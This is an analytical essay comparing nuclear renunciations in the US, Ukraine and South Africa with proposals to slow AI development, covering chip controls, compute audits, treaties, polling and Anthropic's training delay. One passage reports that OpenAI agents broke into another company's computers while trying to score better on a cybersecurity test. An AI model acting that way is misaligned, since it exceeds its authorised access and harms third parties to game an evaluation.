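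Even the suspicion of a weapons programme is dangerous. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, Putin cited Ukraine's supposed nuclear ambitions as a threat to Russia. In March 2022 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency had no information that would cast doubt on Ukraine's record. In October 2024 Putin said Russia would not let Ukraine acquire nuclear weapons under any circumstances.

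Building a bomb would also put Ukraine's Western support at risk. American law requires the president to end military aid and arms sales to a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device. Ukrainian reactors make more than half of the country's electricity and run largely on fuel from the American company Westinghouse, which the supplier countries allow only for peaceful use. Ukraine could finish a bomb in several years, but it would lose weapons and electricity that it needs now.

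### Would Russia have invaded a nuclear Ukraine?

Yuriy Kostenko, who led Ukraine's talks with Russia in early 1993, told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in June 2026 that the war would not have started if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. This is a harder position than he took after 2014, when he accepted disarmament and criticised only its terms.

The best argument on his side is that deterrence does not need a perfect arsenal. Before invading, Russia would have had to be almost certain that no warhead could reach one of its cities, because no conquest in Ukraine would be worth losing Moscow. The war provides some evidence for this. The United States and its allies have refused to fight Russia directly, and President Biden said in March 2022 that doing so would mean a third world war. If Russia's weapons can keep NATO out of Ukraine, a few Ukrainian weapons might have kept Russia out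 too. Umland, quoted in E-International Relations, thinks Ukraine could have made its arsenal "at least partially operational".

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, however. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In each case the attacker took limited territory and judged that its opponent would not use nuclear weapons over it. Russia took Crimea in a similar way, within weeks and with hardly any shooting. A nuclear-armed Ukraine would have had to threaten Moscow over a peninsula it had already lost, knowing that Russia could reply with its own nuclear weapons. A Ukrainian arsenal would more plausibly have deterred the attempt to capture Kyiv in 2022.

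The best argument for Ukraine's decision to disarm is that keeping the weapons would have been difficult and dangerous. Ukraine would first have had to build a working deterrent in the 1990s, with little money and without provoking a Russian attack. The arsenal would then have passed to Viktor Yanukovych, who became president in 2010 and wanted closer ties with Moscow. He might have given it up. If not, Ukraine would have had nuclear weapons in February 2014, when protesters drove him from Kyiv and the government fell apart.

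Viktor Nazarov, a retired general who advised Ukraine's commander-in-chief from 2021 to 2024, accepts parts of both arguments. He told the news agency Ukrinform in November 2026 that keeping the arsenal probably made strategic sense but was economically impossible, because Ukraine could not fund its conventional forces properly.

The two sides are often answering different questions. Suppose that a working arsenal would have had a 90 per cent chance of preventing the 2022 invasion, but that Ukraine had only a 20 per cent chance of building and keeping one. Deciding to keep the weapons would then have had an 18 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.2) of preventing the invasion. It would also have added some risk of an earlier war, with less Western help. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how someone can be confident that nuclear weapons deter and still think that Ukraine was right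 to give them up. Ukraine's chance of building and keeping an arsenal matters most, and the technical and financial obstacles of the 1990s suggest that it was low.

### South Africa stays non-nuclear

In South Africa, by contrast, no government has tried to reopen the decision. The ANC, which came to power in 1994, had opposed the bombs. Abdul Minty, who had campaigned against them from exile in Oslo, became a senior diplomat and later represented the country at the IAEA. In 1995, when the NPT's members had to decide how long to extend it, South Africa helped broker the agreement that made it permanent.

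South Africa then joined two more treaties against nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which opened for signature in April 1996, makes all of Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its members may not develop, make or test nuclear explosives or let anyone station them on their territory, and they must declare and destroy any they made earlier. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. In 2019 South Africa also ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it is the only member of that treaty to have built nuclear weapons of its own.

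South African governments have not given up nuclear technology. They have refused American requests to part with the HEU from the bombs, and in 2008 the government adopted a nuclear energy policy that included enriching uranium again for power stations, though it has not built the enrichment plant. South African officials have consistently said that disarming does not oblige a country to give up peaceful nuclear work, a position consistent with the NPT.

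Private individuals have caused more trouble than the government. In September 2004 police found eleven shipping containers of enrichment equipment at a factory south of Johannesburg. The equipment was meant for Libya, which bought from the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The state prosecuted two men, who pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences.

### Why the results differ

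| | US reprocessing | Ukraine's weapons | South Africa's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential policy, with no law against reprocessing | NPT | NPT, African zone treaty, ban treaty and a domestic law |
| What remains | Laboratories, companies and separated plutonium | Missile engineers, reactors and spent fuel, but no HEU | HEU and people who know how to enrich uranium |
| Price of reversal | A costly plant that a later president might stop | Western aid, reactor fuel and probably heavier Russian attacks | Sanctions and the loss of a hard-won reputation |
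| Change in need | Some growth, from new reactors and the effort to replace Russian fuel | Much greater since 2014 | Little or none |

South Africa could probably return to nuclear weapons faster than Ukraine, but has shown much less interest in doing so. For 35 years it has been able to restart its programme, but no neighbour has given it a reason to. We can therefore judge how quickly a country could change course from what it kept, but we learn little from this about whether it will want to.

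Law explains less of the difference than one might expect. Ukraine and South Africa have the same obligations under the NPT, yet public debate about the bomb is intense in Ukraine and almost absent in South Africa. The United States had no law against commercial reprocessing, yet companies built no plants. Legal force mattered most in South Carolina, where the state could use the courts to make the federal government keep its promise. In 2014, nobody could use the courts to enforce the promises made to Ukraine.

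Ukraine's restraint now depends more on its government than on public enthusiasm for it, and the government's restraint depends heavily on other countries. As long as Western weapons and money help Ukraine survive, it has a lot to lose by leaving the NPT. If Western governments withdrew that help for reasons of their own, Ukraine would have much less to lose, although it would still need to find the material for a bomb.

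## What the cases imply for governing AI and other technologies

The United States, South Africa and Ukraine each gave up a nuclear technology in circumstances that made it unusually easy. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because advocates of slowing it often cite nuclear history as proof that governments can hold back a powerful technology. Each of six conditions helped at least one of the three countries.

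| Condition | US reprocessing | South Africa's bombs | Ukraine's warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people could decide | Yes, the president and the NRC | Yes, de Klerk and a small committee | Partly, because the Rada could delay |
| The technology needed a scarce material | Yes, plutonium that only a reprocessing plant could separate | Yes, HEU from a single plant | Yes, warheads that Ukraine could not replace |
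| The holder gained little from it | Mostly, though high uranium prices made this less clear in 1977 | Yes, by 1989 | Mostly, because Kyiv could not launch the missiles |
| Someone paid compensation | No, Barnwell's owner sued and lost | Hardly any | Yes, reactor fuel, debt relief and help with dismantling |
| A treaty gave the choice a recognised status | No, the NPT allows reprocessing | Yes, the NPT | Yes, the NPT |
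| Outsiders could check | Yes, a plant was large and needed a licence | Yes, but only after the bombs were gone | Yes, for missiles and silos, and partly for warheads |

In all three cases, for the most part, the technology depended on scarce material and had little value to its holder. The scarcity made restraint easier to carry out and check, but it does not explain the choice, because every country that kept its bombs needed the same material. In South Africa, a small committee under P. W. Botha built the bombs and another under F. W. de Klerk scrapped them, so having few decision-makers can speed up a technology as well as stop it.

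The clearest difference between the countries that gave up a technology and those that kept it is how much they valued it. France continued reprocessing because its government and utilities wanted to, and Pakistan kept its bombs because it fears India. A society is therefore much more likely to give up a technology when the people who control the technology no longer expect much from it.

### Maas on technologies that nobody built

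Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog covers more than nuclear bombs. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and risk, and ended its weather-control programmes after treaties banned them. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early computer network. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

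Some governments gave up a technology because they thought it would not work or would cost too much, and others because of infighting or diplomatic bargaining. In a few cases they were worried about risk, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure. Maas concludes that lawyers and officials have more ways to influence a technology's future than people assume.

The list is better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than that societies refuse valuable ones. Some of its cases reflect ignorance, as when English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others involve projects of doubtful worth, such as an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals.

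Maas identifies three features that helped a government or company hold back on its own: development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the technology; and the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that AI had these features only weakly or not at all. Since then, AI companies have found many more products to sell, which makes restraint harder, but public unease has become widespread.

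### Many companies and a product that already sells

When Allied-General gave up on Barnwell in 1981, no American competitor was waiting to take its customers. An AI company that stopped would soon fall behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better for itself by carrying on.

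Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in them. Carter also hoped to lead by example, but the United States succeeded most in the 1970s where it could withhold something other countries wanted. Amodei's method has a better chance than Carter's in one respect, because AI companies compete for the same few researchers. But it gives rivals a reason to copy practices that recruits like, which may not include slowing down.

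AI is also valuable at every stage of its development. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) contrasts AI, whose usefulness rises gradually with performance, with nuclear weapons, which a state either has or does not have. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* (AI Safety Fundamentals) makes a related argument that once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but nobody can yet see a similar point at which better AI would stop being worth having.

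AI's value increases gradually, so no obvious line separates acceptable models from dangerous ones, which makes a ban harder to draft. It also makes partial restraint easier. A company that delays its next model can still sell its current one, whereas South Africa could not partly give up its status as a nuclear power.

The nuclear cases suggest one reason why AI companies might hold back without being forced. South Africa's 1988 memo argued that the bombs would endanger the country in the emergency they were meant for. An AI system could similarly harm a developer that cannot control it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models, Axios reported. Holding back for this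 reason is self-interested, as was much of what de Klerk did.

### Computer chips as the counterpart of plutonium

Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, just as anyone with a bomb drawing could copy the drawing. But training and running the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and the supply of these chips is concentrated, according to AI Frontiers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design.

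AI Frontiers nevertheless rejects the comparison between AI chips and plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better software can do more with fewer chips. If freely available models are nearly as good as the best ones, states also have less need for the controlled chips.

Supporters of chip controls accept some of these limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the work of Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to control than data or software because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. They concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a company that releases a trained model undoes much of the benefit of controlling chips. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of new models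 better than they can stop the spread of existing ones.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. They would move most of the 64 per cent to customers and safety research. They estimate that capping the share used to make models more capable at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year.

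This resembles how the IAEA checked South Africa's uranium. A company's chips can do only so much work in a month, so the uses it reports should add up to that total. Inspectors could measure uranium-235 wherever it was, but chips do much the same arithmetic whatever the purpose, so an auditor would have to judge whether a given job was safety research or an attempt to build a more powerful model. Companies would have a strong reason to describe their work as safety research.

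### Payment, treaties and simple rules

Ukraine received more than $1 billion in compensation, by Budjeryn's estimate, and the United States spent another $630 million on dismantling. AI companies would want far more compensation. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No government is likely to buy the industry out. Some proposals would instead compensate countries in kind. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's plan for countries that regulate advanced AI to share its benefits with others and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs.

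The NPT gave South Africa and Ukraine a recognised category of states to join, in which they could be treated as respectable members. AI has no equivalent treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack and wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union had rejected the American Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead. China would probably raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the present ranking of countries.

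Governments have held talks in Geneva since 2014 on rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a binding treaty would cover only one military use of AI, so it would not slow the development of more capable models.

Paul Scharre, whose work AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts, found that complete weapons bans have tended to last better than rules about how to use a weapon. European countries refrained from using poison gas against each other in the Second World War partly because "no gas" was a simple rule and each side feared retaliation. Attempts to spare civilians from bombing failed, partly because the line between allowed and forbidden bombing was much less clear. A ban on machines that choose human targets would be fairly simple, but a limit on how capable an AI model may become would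 be less clear, like the bombing rules.

Anthropic has pointed to the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a wider AI slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Anthropic said the leading developers would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the company's call was genuine.

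### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, and most of those also stress its limits. Critics point out that software is hard to monitor, that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima.

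Hatz replies that comparing two very different things can still be useful. Nuclear history has given researchers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and arms races. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because presidents and prime ministers once seriously considered international control of atomic energy.

This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker one of relying on it, because almost any comparison will look useful if similarities count as models and differences as warnings. The review also excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or recommending anything for AI, so it probably left out some sceptics.

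In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions the critics' claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She points out that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where that line lies. Governments negotiated it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. The argument over Barnwell was one such dispute, since the same plutonium could fuel a reactor or a bomb.

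AI Frontiers favors governing AI through existing bodies, such as those that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. That would suit most uses of AI, but because these bodies mainly make widely available products safe, they are less suited to deciding whether a company should build a more powerful system at all, which is the question that reprocessing raised in 1976.

Readers can avoid much of this dispute by asking which conditions from the three cases apply to AI instead of whether AI is "like" nuclear technology. AI is hard to give up because many actors make decisions about it and because it is valuable to its holders. Value to the holder mattered most in the nuclear cases. The need for scarce materials and the ability to check compliance are more favorable to restraint, mainly because AI depends on chips. If that is right, chip controls would help governments enforce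 a decision to slow down but would do little to persuade them to make one.

### Public opinion about AI

Few Americans had a view on plutonium in 1976, but most have one on AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported these results:

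| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In an earlier *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

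CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Polls also give little evidence of how many people would change their vote over AI, and the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party handles it better. President Trump has resisted a slowdown even though 67 per cent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord falls well short of what most voters told pollsters they wanted.

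The public may have more influence over data centres than over AI software. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Local opponents have the kind of power that California used against new reactors, though companies can build elsewhere.

The United States therefore has much stronger public support for restraining AI than it had for giving up reprocessing, but fewer of the other conditions that favor restraint. If the government does slow AI, public opinion could be a cause this time, because people formed their preference before the decision. If it does not, public pressure will have failed to bring about the kind of restraint that a few officials and lawyers achieved in the 1970s.

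### Anthropic's delay and what it achieved

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

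The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's delay of one training run will have a tiny effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, but considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research.

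Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones, and he proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models how such waits would affect the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The modelled delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and that model would be only slightly worse.

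| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
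| 15 per cent cap on computing for more capable models | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their proposal on the project's blog. Nobody can test the figures yet, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them as AI progress speeds up. But the ranking is plausible, because a limit on all research should matter more than a delay to one project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of these measures, only the cap is estimated to add close to that much time.

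The delay may have more value as a precedent. Anthropic has shown that a leading company can postpone a valuable project without an accident or a legal order. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests the delay did not alarm investors, though they may have been reacting to other news. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could help verify its pacing, but it can still end the delay whenever it likes.

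Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race ahead, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This recalls the argument that American diplomats could not ask other countries to forgo plutonium while American companies were separating it, and a pause might likewise make a request to slow AI more credible. Experience in the 1970s suggests that Washington would also need something to offer or withhold, and access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate.

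### What is lost when a useful technology stops

The countries that made the three nuclear decisions lost fairly little by them, at least at first. A society that gave up AI could lose far more. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but if AI speeds up medical research even moderately, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived.

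Nobody will be able to identify most of the people who lose out when a society gives up a technology. Maas warns that we overlook past restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, and we overlook the losses from restraint for the same reason. The successful examples that advocates of restraint cite may seem to have done little harm partly because nobody can count those losses.

The case for delaying AI depends as much on how much safer the delay would make it as on how dangerous it is. Suppose that a year's delay led to a million deaths, and that uncontrolled AI might kill a billion people. The delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of that disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out wealth, freedom and the interests of future generations. A pause without useful safety work would lead to just as many deaths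 and would not reduce the risk.

Restrictions can also reach further than lawmakers intend. California's legislators were worried about nuclear waste, and their law helped end a planned power station. A cap on computing power could likewise hold back research into drugs or weather, depending on how regulators defined the work it covered. A restriction can discourage people even after the government lifts it, as investors' caution after Barnwell suggests. A country that stops alone may also lose ground to others. French reprocessing did the United States little harm, but Amodei fears that authoritarian governments would gain a decisive advantage from building powerful AI first. These are better reasons to keep a slowdown short and well defined than to reject one, since a limited delay keeps most of the benefits.

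### Why a broken promise makes the next bargain harder

Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum gives any government asked to hold back on AI a reason to ask what will happen if the other side cheats. Ukraine's two bargains with Russia suggest that an agreement is safer when both sides deliver in stages. The exchange of warheads for reactor fuel worked this way, but the security assurances failed because Russia broke them long after Ukraine had handed over all its warheads, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

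An AI agreement could follow the first pattern. Countries could slow AI development in stages, with inspections at each stage, and receive chips or access to advanced models in return. Each would keep enough engineers and computing power to resume if the others broke the agreement. South Africa kept the means to restart its nuclear weapons program and has still held back for decades. The drawback is that keeping those engineers and computing power would also make the agreement easy to leave, and a country that resumed in secret might gain a lead of several months before anyone noticed.

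Companies will also remember how governments have treated them. Allied-General built Barnwell with official encouragement, but the courts later ruled that this encouragement was not a promise. AI companies that agree to a voluntary slowdown have no legal protection if the government later favours a rival that refused. A law binding all AI companies would address this better than another voluntary accord, though the next Congress could repeal it.
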